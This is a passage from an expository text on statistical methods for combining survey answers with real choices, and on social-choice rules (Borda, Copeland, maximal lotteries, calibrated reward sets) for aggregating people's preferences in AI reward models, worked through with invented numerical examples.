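This is also the main weakness of the privacy figure in the invented example. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 corrects for noise, but it assumes that people don't exaggerate how much they care about privacy more than they do for accuracy or speed. If they give privacy twice as much weight in the survey as in real choices, relative to the other features, the right coefficient on the choice scale is 0.4, not 0.8. The developer can't detect this from her data because she has no real choices about privacy to compare with the survey answers. She could find out by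 offering the feature to a small random group of users before using the figure in a forecast.

### The Swait-Louviere test

Now suppose the survey's coefficient for waiting is −0.10 instead of −0.25. Accuracy has half as much weight in the survey as in real choices (μ = 0.5), but waiting has only a fifth as much (μ = 0.2), so no single μ fits both. For five more correct answers, people accept 50 more seconds of waiting in the survey but only 20 in real choices. Extra noise can't cause this difference, because it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. If these estimates are accurate, people's tastes differ between the two sources.

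If the developer pooled the data anyway, her estimates would be a compromise that described neither source. Her privacy figure would also be arbitrary, because converting it using accuracy gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, while using waiting gives 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0.

The estimates could also disagree by chance. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. The analyst fits one model to the choices and another to the survey, then fits a joint model in which both sources share β but μ is free. The separate models always fit at least as well because they have more free parameters, so the test checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain.

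Suppose the log-likelihood is −1,200 for the choices and −2,300 for the survey, or −3,500 together, and −3,504 for the joint model. The test statistic is twice the difference:

−2 × [−3,504 − (−1,200 − 2,300)] = 8

To interpret the statistic, the developer counts how many coefficients she gave up by pooling. The separate models have five (accuracy and waiting in each source, and privacy in the survey) and the joint model has four (accuracy, waiting, privacy and μ), so the test has one degree of freedom. If tastes were the same in both sources, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 8 only about 0.5% of the time, so she rejects pooling.

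In general, the test has one fewer degree of freedom than there are shared features. With only one shared feature, some μ will always make the sources agree, so there is nothing to test. A project that hopes to combine a survey with records of real choices should therefore include in the survey several features that the records already cover.

The joint model has to leave μ free. If the developer fixed it at 1, a large enough sample would lead her to reject pooling in the original example too, where people's tastes were identical and only the noise differed.

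The test result also depends on how much data she has. With a quarter as many decisions and the same pattern, the log-likelihoods would be −300, −575 and −876. The statistic would be 2, so she wouldn't reject pooling, even though people would still accept 20 seconds in one source and 50 in the other. With millions of votes, she would reject pooling over differences too small to matter. She should look at the trade-offs themselves as well as the test. Alsaleh and colleagues fitted models to the trips alone and to both sources together but not to the survey alone, so their results don't show whether their data would pass the test.

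### What to do when the test rejects pooling

The developer could let some coefficients differ between the sources. If she gives waiting a separate coefficient in each source and shares only accuracy, μ is 0.5 and the privacy coefficient is 0.8 on the choice scale. If she instead shares waiting and lets accuracy differ, μ is 0.2 and the privacy coefficient is 2.0. Both versions fit exactly as well as the separate models, so she can't tell from the data which is right.

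She needs a reason from outside the data, and the laboratory experiment on delays provides one. People in it gave less weight to a hypothetical wait than to a real one, which supports letting the weight on waiting differ between statements and choices. The gap in this example is larger than the one in the experiment, though, and would need some further explanation.

The decision is easier with more shared features. The developer can plot each survey coefficient against the matching coefficient from real choices. If only the noise differs, the points lie close to a straight line through zero, and the slope of the line is μ. If five of six points lie on the line and the point for waiting doesn't, waiting is probably the only feature whose coefficients differ for another reason. If she then lets waiting have a separate coefficient in each source, she should check the revised model on new data,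 since freeing the worst-fitting coefficient will nearly always make a model fit the original data better.

If most of the points are far from any line, keeping two models is safer. She can use the choices to predict what people will do with the assistants on offer, and the survey to rank features that don't exist yet. She then can't forecast how many users would switch to an assistant that deletes conversations, but a pooled model's forecast would have no sound basis.

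She may also find that the fault is in the design. The survey may have described one assistant as "a little slower", while users of the real one waited half a minute. Asking respondents to wait for an answer before they choose would make the two tasks more alike. Or the survey may have reached many retired people who don't mind waiting, while the records come mostly from office workers. With matched data, she can check this by fitting both models to the same people.

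Data on real choices can also be biased. If patient people are more likely to try a slow assistant, the users who experience long waits will tend to mind them less than other people do. Their records will then understate how much waiting matters to everyone else. The joint model doesn't correct this bias, so when stated preferences differ from real choices, the cause may be an unusual group of users rather than a bad survey.

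### Using statements to sort people into types

To correct this problem in the choices, Méango and colleagues use survey answers only to find out which people are alike. They don't assume that people will do what they say, or even that people weigh features the same way in both settings.

Suppose an assistant has an optional memory of past conversations, and half of its users have turned it on. The developer wants to know what share of all users would renew their subscriptions if everyone had it. Before the feature came out, she asked users how likely they would be to renew with it. There are two types of user (the numbers are invented):

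| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 50% | 50% |
| Share of users who turned memory on | 80% | 20% |
| Stated chance of renewing with memory | 95% | 60% |
| Share who renewed, among those with memory on | 70% | 20% |

Among users with memory on, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% renewed. This raw rate is too high for users in general, because enthusiasts were more likely to turn the feature on. To correct it, the developer takes the renewal rate of each type and weights it by that type's share of all users:

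0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

If she had believed the survey, she would have expected 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% to renew. Both types exaggerated a lot, the sceptics by 40 points, but this doesn't affect the corrected rate because she used the answers only to tell the types apart. If the sceptics had said 80% instead of 60%, she would still have got 45%.

Real people fall into more than two types, so it helps to ask each person about several scenarios. Méango and colleagues give the example of job-seekers stating their chance of accepting various offers. One says 90% every time, while another says 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it is low. Both may overstate their willingness to work, but the pattern of their answers shows that the second cares much more about pay.

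The correction depends on three conditions. Users of the same type must not differ in any other way that affects both whether they turned memory on and whether they renewed. Every type must include some users with memory on, or the developer has no renewal rate to use for that type. And different types must give different answers. If the sceptics had wanted to please the company and said 95% like the enthusiasts, she couldn't have told the two apart and would have been left with 60%. Méango and colleagues say their method fails under this kind of social pressure.

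This approach relies less on the survey and more on the choices than the joint model does. It takes renewal rates from people who have a feature, so it can't value one that nobody has used. It therefore can't help with the assistant that deletes conversations. When a feature exists, as memory does, the developer can check the correction by turning memory on for a random sample of users. If about 45% of them renew, the types captured the differences that mattered.

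Méango and colleagues prove that the method loses most of its value, even with matched data, if the survey asks people to pick a range, such as 60–80%. People in the same range may be of different types, and those with memory on may be mostly one type while those without it are mostly another. The survey adds to what the choices alone show only if, in some range, everyone with memory on made the same decision. The analyst can recover some of the lost information by also assuming, for example, that people who state a higher chance are more likely to act. Asking for exact percentages is better, though rounding to the nearest ten causes a milder form of the same problem.

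### Statements and choices from different people

Often the survey answers and the choices come from different people. Suppose the developer has renewal records and a separate anonymous survey that asks users about renewing and whether they have memory on. She still knows that, of the users with memory on, 60% renewed and 80% are enthusiasts, but she can't tell which enthusiasts renewed.

Suppose 100 users have memory on, 80 of them enthusiasts and 20 sceptics, and 60 of the 100 renewed. If all 20 sceptics renewed, so did 40 enthusiasts, which gives renewal rates of 100% for sceptics and 50% for enthusiasts, and a corrected rate of 75%. If no sceptics renewed, 60 enthusiasts did, which gives rates of 0% and 75%, and a corrected rate of 37.5%. Her data fit both cases and everything in between, so she can only put bounds on the corrected rate. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the bounds, because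 she still wouldn't know which answer goes with which decision.

| What the developer has | Share of all users who would renew with memory |
|---|---|
| Renewal records only | 30–80% |
| Renewal records and a separate survey | 37.5–75% |
| The same, assuming that enthusiasts renew at least as often as sceptics | 37.5–60% |
| Renewals and survey answers from the same people | 45% |

The range in the first row is wide because half of the users don't have memory on, and without a survey she knows nothing about whether they would renew if they did. If none of them renewed, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 60% = 30%, and if all of them did, it would be 80%. The separate survey narrows the range from 50 points to 37.5. Few people would dispute the assumption that those who say they are more likely to renew really are more likely to, and adding it narrows the range to 22.5 points.

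Méango and colleagues simulated a population to see how narrow such bounds can become. With choices alone, the bounds were 50 points apart. Adding a separate survey and each person's gender narrowed the gap to 33 points, and two further assumptions narrowed it to 8. These were strong assumptions, that statements are fairly closely related to decisions and that one of the variables used has no effect of its own on the decision. The researchers could make sure that both held because they were simulating the population.

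Keeping the sources separate has the advantage that answering the survey can't influence anyone's later choices. Researchers who can't link their data for privacy reasons can still learn something if they sample both groups from the same population and record the same background details for each.

### Poor health and retirement

Méango and colleagues applied their method to the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 Americans every two years. In 2016, the survey asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working for pay in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018, it recorded their health and whether they were working. The researchers studied people who were aged 50 to 65 and in the labour force in 2016. About 880 of them had answered the 2016 questions and reported their health and work status in 2018.

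In 2016, 15% of the people whose health turned out to be poor were already out of work, compared with 7% of the rest. They had also put their chances of working about 5 to 7 points lower in every scenario, including good health. Some of the difference in employment in 2018 may therefore have had causes other than health.

The table shows how many percentage points poor health adds to the probability of being out of work. The combined estimate compares people whose earlier answers were similar.

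| Estimate | Everyone | Ages 50–59 | Ages 60–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers taken literally | 24.2 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Actual choices | 15.8 | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| Combined | 13.8 | 16.3 | 11.6 |
| Margin of error of the combined estimate | ±8 | ±10 | ±18 |

People were good at predicting whether they would be working in good health. Their answers implied that 14.3% would be out of work, and 15.2% of those in good health were. They were less accurate about poor health. Their answers implied that 38.5% would be out of work, but only 31.0% of those in poor health were. Perhaps people find it harder to predict what they will do in circumstances they haven't experienced.

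The combined estimate is close to the one from actual choices and well below the one from statements. Méango and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, the gap between what people said and what they did was a bigger problem in this study than unmeasured differences between healthy and unhealthy people. However, the margin of error is wide enough that correcting for those differences could plausibly have lowered the estimate by up to 10 points or raised it by up to 6. Among people aged 60 to 65, the combined estimate is too imprecise to rule out even the estimate from statements.

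The researchers also analysed the data as if they couldn't link the answers to the choices. When gender was the only background detail the two sets of data shared, the 95% confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points. The unlinked data therefore showed that poor health keeps some people from working, but not whether the effect is small or large.

All the combined results depend on people's stated chances capturing every unmeasured difference that affects both their health and their work. Méango and colleagues point out that the closeness of the combined estimate to the one from actual choices doesn't confirm this. The two would also be close if the stated chances had missed the differences that mattered, because correcting for them would then have changed the estimate little.

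The answers may not have captured everything. At least half of the respondents put their chance of working if they were in good health at 100%, so only their answers about poor health could distinguish them from one another. Some causes also arise after people answer. For example, a woman whose factory closes in 2017 may lose her job and then become ill, which her 2016 answers would not reflect. And because people rated their health at the same time as they reported whether they were working, those who had stopped working may have rated their health worse than they would have if they still had a job.

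## Combining people and countries in one preference model

A joint model of stated and revealed preferences can show that people give less weight to waiting time in surveys than in real choices, but it can't determine which of these an assistant should follow. Developers of a global preference model have to decide this for many countries at once. They also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the method they use can change which option ranks first even if every record is accurate.

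### Which source should count

Choices show what people do when they have to pick, without anyone having to interpret what they say. This is a strong argument for relying on choices to predict behaviour. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, for example, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did. Even *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025), which warns against training AI on observed behaviour, accepts that doing so can improve performance. Its example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. The developers reported that it performed better than larger models at lower cost.

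The main objection is that people's choices break rules they themselves accept. For example, almost everyone agrees that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Rodemann and colleagues cite many studies in which people who endorse this rule violate it, especially when they have many options and the situation is changing. They argue that an AI trained on such choices would copy people's confusion instead of serving their interests.

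Considered statements avoid some of these slips. Someone who has thought about how an assistant should treat her can state a principle that covers cases she hasn't met yet, and disown choices she made in haste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more ambitious version, in which an AI infers what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. But a developer can't observe what someone would want after reflection, so she may substitute her own opinion. People also change their minds for reasons other than learning. If a man takes up a religion, or slowly gets used to an oppressive workplace, his later preferences aren't better informed than his earlier ones, and it isn't obvious which are his real preferences.

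Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that stated and revealed preferences are both the wrong target. They distinguish elicited preferences (what people report when a developer asks them), welfare preferences (what is good for them personally) and all-things-considered preferences (what they think best after considering everyone). If most users tell a developer they would enjoy an assistant that can write out copyrighted stories, their answers are a fair guide to what they would enjoy, but don't show whether they think it would be right. Similarly, a rater who judges which of two answers is less harmful is applying a standard that may have little to do with what she would like to read.

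On this view, an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate these standards. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, leave hard personal choices to that person and refuse to help them hurt others. Preferences would still be useful as evidence of what these standards require.

People also disagree about standards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a written constitution for an AI is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict. Standards can still reduce the disagreement. For example, people who disagree about how long an answer should be may all accept that an assistant should follow each user's instruction about length.

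Rodemann and colleagues also want developers to train AI on explicit principles, but for statistical reasons. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part, tend to agree with any statement or favour the first item on a list. Their experiment gives only weak support for training on principles. They compared two ways of choosing each next word from the same language model. One did better on a measure of coherence and lack of repetition, and the other on a measure of similarity to human writing. Human evaluators preferred the text from the first method, by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency. Since people's observed preferences decided which measure was better, the result is a reason to choose a measure carefully but doesn't justify ignoring what people prefer.

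They also recommend building rational principles into the questions. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, a survey can record that she prefers A to C without asking. This saves time and guarantees consistent answers. But if her first answer was a slip, the survey will rely on it and skip the question that could have revealed the mistake.

None of these positions works for every question, so a developer should choose a rule for each type:

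| Question | Evidence to rely on most | How to combine people | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long or formal should answers to this user be? | Her current instruction, checked against her choices | No need to | Her instruction may not say what she means |
| Which existing features will people use? | Choices with real costs | Add up the predictions | Heavy use may be a habit people regret |
| Which new features would people want? | Choices between described options, with some real payments | Average within each population | People may exaggerate some features more than others |
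| Could an answer harm other people? | Judgments of those it could harm | Give them extra weight or a veto | Someone has to decide who is affected |
| How should an assistant treat a moral or political dispute? | Considered statements, with reasons | Look for an answer that several sides accept | The answer may be bland |
| Is a claim true? | Evidence about the claim | Don't take a vote | The developer may misjudge the evidence |

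The row on harm follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect most directly. These raters also tend to know more about it. If only five of 100 raters recognise an antisemitic trope, for example, the average of all 100 ratings will make the text look nearly harmless, even though the five understand it best. When raters seriously disagree, a developer could even go by the person who objects most strongly. For copyrighted stories, she could give the copyright holders a veto. These rules protect minorities, but they also let a few people block something that many others want.

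### Separating method from country

When a developer combines countries, a difference in how she collected the data can look like a difference in what people want. Suppose 50% of people in each of two countries support a feature, and surveys overstate support by 20 points in both. Choices then show 50% support and surveys show 70%. In country A, 10% of the data come from surveys, and in country B, 90%:

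Country A: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%

Country B: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%

A model that pools all the data will show a 16-point gap between countries that agree completely, because it attributes an effect of the method to the country. More data won't remove the gap unless the mix of methods changes. Rodemann and colleagues describe the general problem, in which broad characteristics such as age or sex can seem to matter more than they do because a study leaves out an important influence.

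The simplest way to prevent this is to use the same mix of surveys and choices in every country. If half of the data came from surveys in both countries, the model would show 60% support in each. That is still 10 points too high, but the false gap disappears. The developer could also compare choices only with choices and surveys only with surveys, which would also show no gap here. Or she could add a term for the collection method to her model, which would estimate the 20-point bias and remove it. But if country A had supplied only choices and country B only surveys, no statistical method could separate a 20-point bias from a 20-point difference in taste.

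A single term for the method is enough only if surveys have the same bias everywhere, and the multinational experiment by Ehmke and colleagues suggests they don't. Suppose surveys overstate support by 20 points in country A but only 5 in country B. With the same 10% and 90% shares, an ordinary regression with one term for the method will estimate the bias at 12.5 points. It will put support at 50.75% in country A and 43.25% in country B, so the false gap is now 7.5 points in the opposite direction.

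To avoid this, the developer needs enough data from both methods in every country to estimate each country's bias separately. Ideally, she would assign people to a method at random, so that those who answer surveys don't differ from those who make choices. The smaller source limits the precision of each estimate. If 100 of country A's 1,000 records are survey answers, the estimate of its survey bias has a margin of error of about 10 points.

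The correction has to take a different form in a reward model, because the model compares the scores of two answers and a term that raises both by the same amount cancels out. The correction must instead capture how a method favours one kind of answer. For example, if people pick balanced answers more often in a survey than in private, the developer can let the weight on balance differ between the two sources and use the weight from private choices to train the assistant.

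Language, device, payment, the version of the AI and experience with it can all cause the same problem if they differ between countries. Rodemann and colleagues note that people's judgments of AI answers may depend on the answers they have seen before. If people in one country have used an assistant for three years and people in another have just started, their votes may differ because of what they are used to. A developer can check this by comparing people in the two countries who have used the assistant for equally long.

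### Making ratings comparable

Even with identical methods, people in different countries may use a rating scale differently. Suppose people in two countries rate answers X and Y from 0 to 100. In country 1, people use the whole scale and give X 30 and Y 70. In country 2, people rarely go below 40 or above 60, and they give X 60 and Y 45. If both countries are weighted equally, X averages 45 and Y averages 57.5, so Y ranks higher.

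The developer might instead measure each rating by its position in the range its country uses. In country 1, X is at 0.30 and Y is at 0.70. In country 2, X is at (60 − 40) / 20 = 1 and Y is at (45 − 40) / 20 = 0.25. The averages are now 0.65 for X and 0.475 for Y, so X wins.

The ratings aren't enough to determine which calculation is right, because people in country 2 may feel strongly but avoid extreme numbers, or they may not care much about either answer. Using the raw average assumes that the narrow range reflects weak feeling, while using the adjusted average assumes that it reflects a habit of avoiding extreme numbers and that both countries feel equally strongly overall. One unusually bad answer in the study could also distort the adjustment by stretching a country's range, which would shrink the adjusted differences between its ratings of all the other answers.

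Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues introduced in 2004, can help researchers compare survey answers across countries. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people, who are described the same way in every country. In the best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people.

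For AI answers, a vignette could describe how much someone wants a particular kind of answer. Ana slightly prefers it but hardly notices when she doesn't get it. Ben would stop using an assistant that didn't provide it. Respondents rate how strongly Ana and Ben feel, and then rate X and Y for themselves on the same scale. The developer can set Ana's level to 0 and Ben's to 1 and convert the other ratings. In this table, country 2 gives X and Y the same ratings in both columns, and only its ratings of Ana and Ben differ (the numbers are invented):

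| | Country 1 | Country 2, if people avoid extremes | Country 2, if people feel less strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Ben | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| X | 30, converted to 0.14 | 60, converted to 1.00 | 60, converted to 0.40 |
| Y | 70, converted to 0.71 | 45, converted to 0.00 | 45, converted to 0.10 |

If people in country 2 give even Ben only 60, their own 60 for X means they want it very much. X averages 0.57 across the two countries and Y averages 0.36. If they give Ben 90, they do use high numbers for strong feelings, so their 60 for X is fairly mild, and Y has the higher average, 0.41 to 0.27.

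The conversion works only if people rate themselves the same way they rate Ana and Ben, and if everyone understands the descriptions alike. Where only one assistant works well in the local language, giving it up is a bigger sacrifice, so people there may see Ben's feelings as stronger than people elsewhere do. The conversion also assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling. A more cautious analyst would record only whether each person's self-rating falls below Ana's, between the two, or above Ben's.

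Adjusting the numbers won't help if people are rating different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a project called Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants meant that the AI's output should be good, while Japanese and German participants meant that the AI should adapt to the individual. A developer who averaged their ratings of "accessibility" would wrongly conclude that they wanted the same thing.

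She also has to decide whether to give each country or each person equal influence. Sample weights can make the data represent the people within each country, but they don't determine how much each country should count. If every country counts equally, a person in a country of one million has 100 times the influence of a person in a country of 100 million. Counting every person equally avoids this, but a few large countries may then determine how the assistant behaves everywhere.

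### Votes, strength of feeling and the Borda count

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of scales, but they don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y by 1 unit of value and 40% prefer Y to X by 3. If everyone picks what they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons. If the developer instead averages the values across everyone, X gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and Y gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so Y wins.

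People make more mistakes when they care less, so either X or Y can win in the same population, depending on how carefully people choose. In the logit model with a scale parameter of 1, the majority picks X only 73% of the time, while the minority picks Y 95% of the time, so X wins only 46% of the comparisons. If everyone chooses more carefully and the scale parameter rises to 3, X wins 57%.

The main theoretical argument for adding up values is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain its role in AI research. If every person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone has the same beliefs, and the AI prefers any option that everyone prefers, then the AI's values must be a weighted sum of people's values. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn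 out to be should consider herself equally likely to be any of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people satisfy these axioms, because people may be unable to compare some options. They also argue that comparing one person's feelings with another's requires a moral judgment, which the theorem doesn't supply. It is easy to judge that one person's severe illness matters more than another's discomfort from wearing a mask. It is much harder to say whether a religious user's wish for answers that reflect her faith is stronger than a secular user's wish for answers that don't.

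In practice, most reward models neither count majorities nor add up values. Raters' judgments can depend on hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater but that the model can't see. A rater's country is hidden context if the model sees only the prompt and the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when judgments depend on hidden context, training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

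An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win if a random rater compared it with a random alternative. The proof is short. When an ordinary reward model's scores, r, fit the judgments as well as they can, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

Here y is the answer and z ranges over the alternatives. The left side is the Borda score. The right side increases with the reward r_y, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

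Suppose a developer collects comparisons of three answers from 100 raters. The 55 raters in country 1 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 45 in country 2 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, for an average win rate of 55%. B wins 45% of comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, for an average of 72.5%. C's average is 22.5%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A. It also predicts that B would beat A 63% of the time, when B wins only 45%.

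This outcome has some appeal because nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics object that this rewards blandness. A developer may accept this rule for political questions but not for jokes.

More troubling, the result depends on which answers the developer included, even if nobody's preferences change. If she had left out C, A would have won. Or suppose the AI that wrote the answers had produced nine versions of A that differed only slightly in wording, and people chose between these versions at random. Each version would have an average win rate of 51%, while B's would fall to 50.5%, so A would win even with C included.

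This problem is realistic because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when others resemble it, but the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar. Two answers that differ only in how formally they address the reader may seem identical to an English speaker and quite different to a Japanese speaker.

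Training the assistant can turn a small difference in scores into a large one. In the example with three answers, B scores about 0.5 higher than A. If the developer sets the strength of training to 1, the standard training objective multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by 1.7. If she sets it to 10, the ratio is multiplied by 200, so an answer that 55% of people prefer can almost disappear.

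The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, which can cause a worse failure. Halpern and colleagues prove that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that suit most of them can reverse a few. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

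The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers several other rules. The table applies them to the 100 raters:

| Rule | What it selects | Winner | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | The answer with the highest average win rate | B | Depends on which answers are in the pool |
| Copeland rule | The answer that wins the most majority votes against others | A | Treats a majority of 51% like one of 99% |
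| Maximal lottery | A random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average | A, every time | Can give different users different answers by chance |
| Sum of values | The answer with the highest total value | Unknown | Needs comparable strengths of feeling |
| Nash welfare | The answer with the highest product of people's values | Unknown | Needs comparable strengths of feeling |

A developer may use the Copeland rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. A reward model trained on these verdicts approximates the Copeland rule.

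A maximal lottery differs from majority rule only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Any single winner would be arbitrary. The maximal lottery selects each answer a third of the time.

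Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities, so when two answers have the same total utility, it favours the more equal one. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to each of two people, and another is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other. Both sums are 4, but the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so Nash welfare ranks the first answer higher.

Halpern and colleagues also report how much of the highest achievable total value each rule can guarantee. Suppose each person values every answer between 0 and 1, makes one comparison, and chooses according to the logit model. When the scale parameter μ is large, no rule based on these comparisons can guarantee more than about 2/μ of that total, or a tenth when μ = 20. Maximal lotteries reach this limit. The Borda count can't guarantee more than about 1/μ, or a twentieth when μ = 20, and may do worse. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much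 smaller. The guarantee weakens as μ grows because people then choose their favourite more consistently, and someone who always picks her favourite votes the same way whether she cares a little or a lot.

Collecting slightly more from each person may help more than changing the rule for combining their answers. If raters split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or two groups may have strong, opposite preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about how people's tastes vary. Asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can also help.

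### Keeping more than one ranking

A developer can also question whether to pick a single winning answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to questions about life in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. This gave 321 sets of judgments, one per person per prompt. In 70% of these sets, the person accepted more than one answer. For 79% of prompts, a majority of the three raters accepted at least two of the same answers, so picking one winner would have discarded another that a majority accepted.

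Chua and colleagues call the discarded answers hidden consensus, but the 79% figure is weak evidence of agreement. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study therefore shows that people accept many answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Chua and colleagues do give examples in which people had good reasons for accepting an answer that lost. They also acknowledge that the study, with only three raters per prompt and 20 participants, can't describe Malaysians in general.

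The main lesson is that a forced choice would have recorded a winner in every case and hidden that people were often happy with the alternatives. A developer who asks both which answers are acceptable and which is best may find that one answer suits nearly everybody, even if it is few people's favourite.

Sometimes she can also write a better answer. Chua and colleagues use the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An assistant can explain both dates in two sentences. This doesn't work when people want opposite things, for example when some want an assistant to sound human and others want it not to.

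For such cases, the developer could train a separate reward model for each group. In the example with the 100 raters, country 1 would get A and country 2 would get B, so everyone would get their first choice. But the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues showed that real countries are not so uniform. Each model also needs enough data from its group. Smaller groups describe people better but leave less data for each model. Grouping people by their past choices avoids stereotypes about nationality but requires several choices from each person.

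*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require groups. It trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, models with a combined weight of 0.6 should score X higher.

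The reward models in the set are trained one at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to capture. In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks a winner could. If 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, a model that always picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16, because it treats people as unanimous. An ordinary reward model can also predict the 60% share, so the comparison overstates the improvement. But an assistant trained hard to maximise the ordinary model's score would still give X nearly every time.

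The method needs several judgments of each pair, because a single person's vote can't show that people are split 60–40. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair, and in the one with 10, the judgments came from AI models instead of people. The developer also has to train each additional reward model, and an assistant to match it if they want one.

A calibrated set may not contain anyone's actual views. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, C, A and half A, C, B. A developer who saw only the pairs might train a model that ranks B first, although nobody in the population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't identify the true groups from pairwise data. To find out people's first choices, the developer would have to ask for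 full rankings or for the best of several answers.

She must then decide how to use the set of models. She could show users several answers, let them choose which model to follow, or pick a model at random each time according to its weight. Picking at random preserves variety, which is useful for stories and images, but it often gives people an answer they don't prefer. If 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y, random picking gives people their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always giving X would satisfy 60%. Halpern and colleagues add that for highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reproducing the split.

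Personalised models adapt to each user. Because each person makes few choices, developers usually assume that everyone's tastes combine a few common patterns, and estimate only how much each pattern contributes to a new user's tastes. Participants in PRISM-X picked the personally adapted model only slightly more often than the one trained on everyone's ratings. Halpern and colleagues also warn in their social choice survey that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

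People have mixed views on personalisation. In the free-text answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, 12% of people asked for an AI that adapts to the situation or the user, and about 1% explicitly didn't want personalisation. But 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Some people want an AI that adapts to them without being biased or trying to influence them, and an assistant that learns a user's politics and answers accordingly would adapt at the expense of neutrality.

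Personalisation is least suitable when an answer affects someone other than the user. About 11% of people mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. Letting users choose their own guardrails would satisfy both sides but would not protect people whom a user wants to harm.
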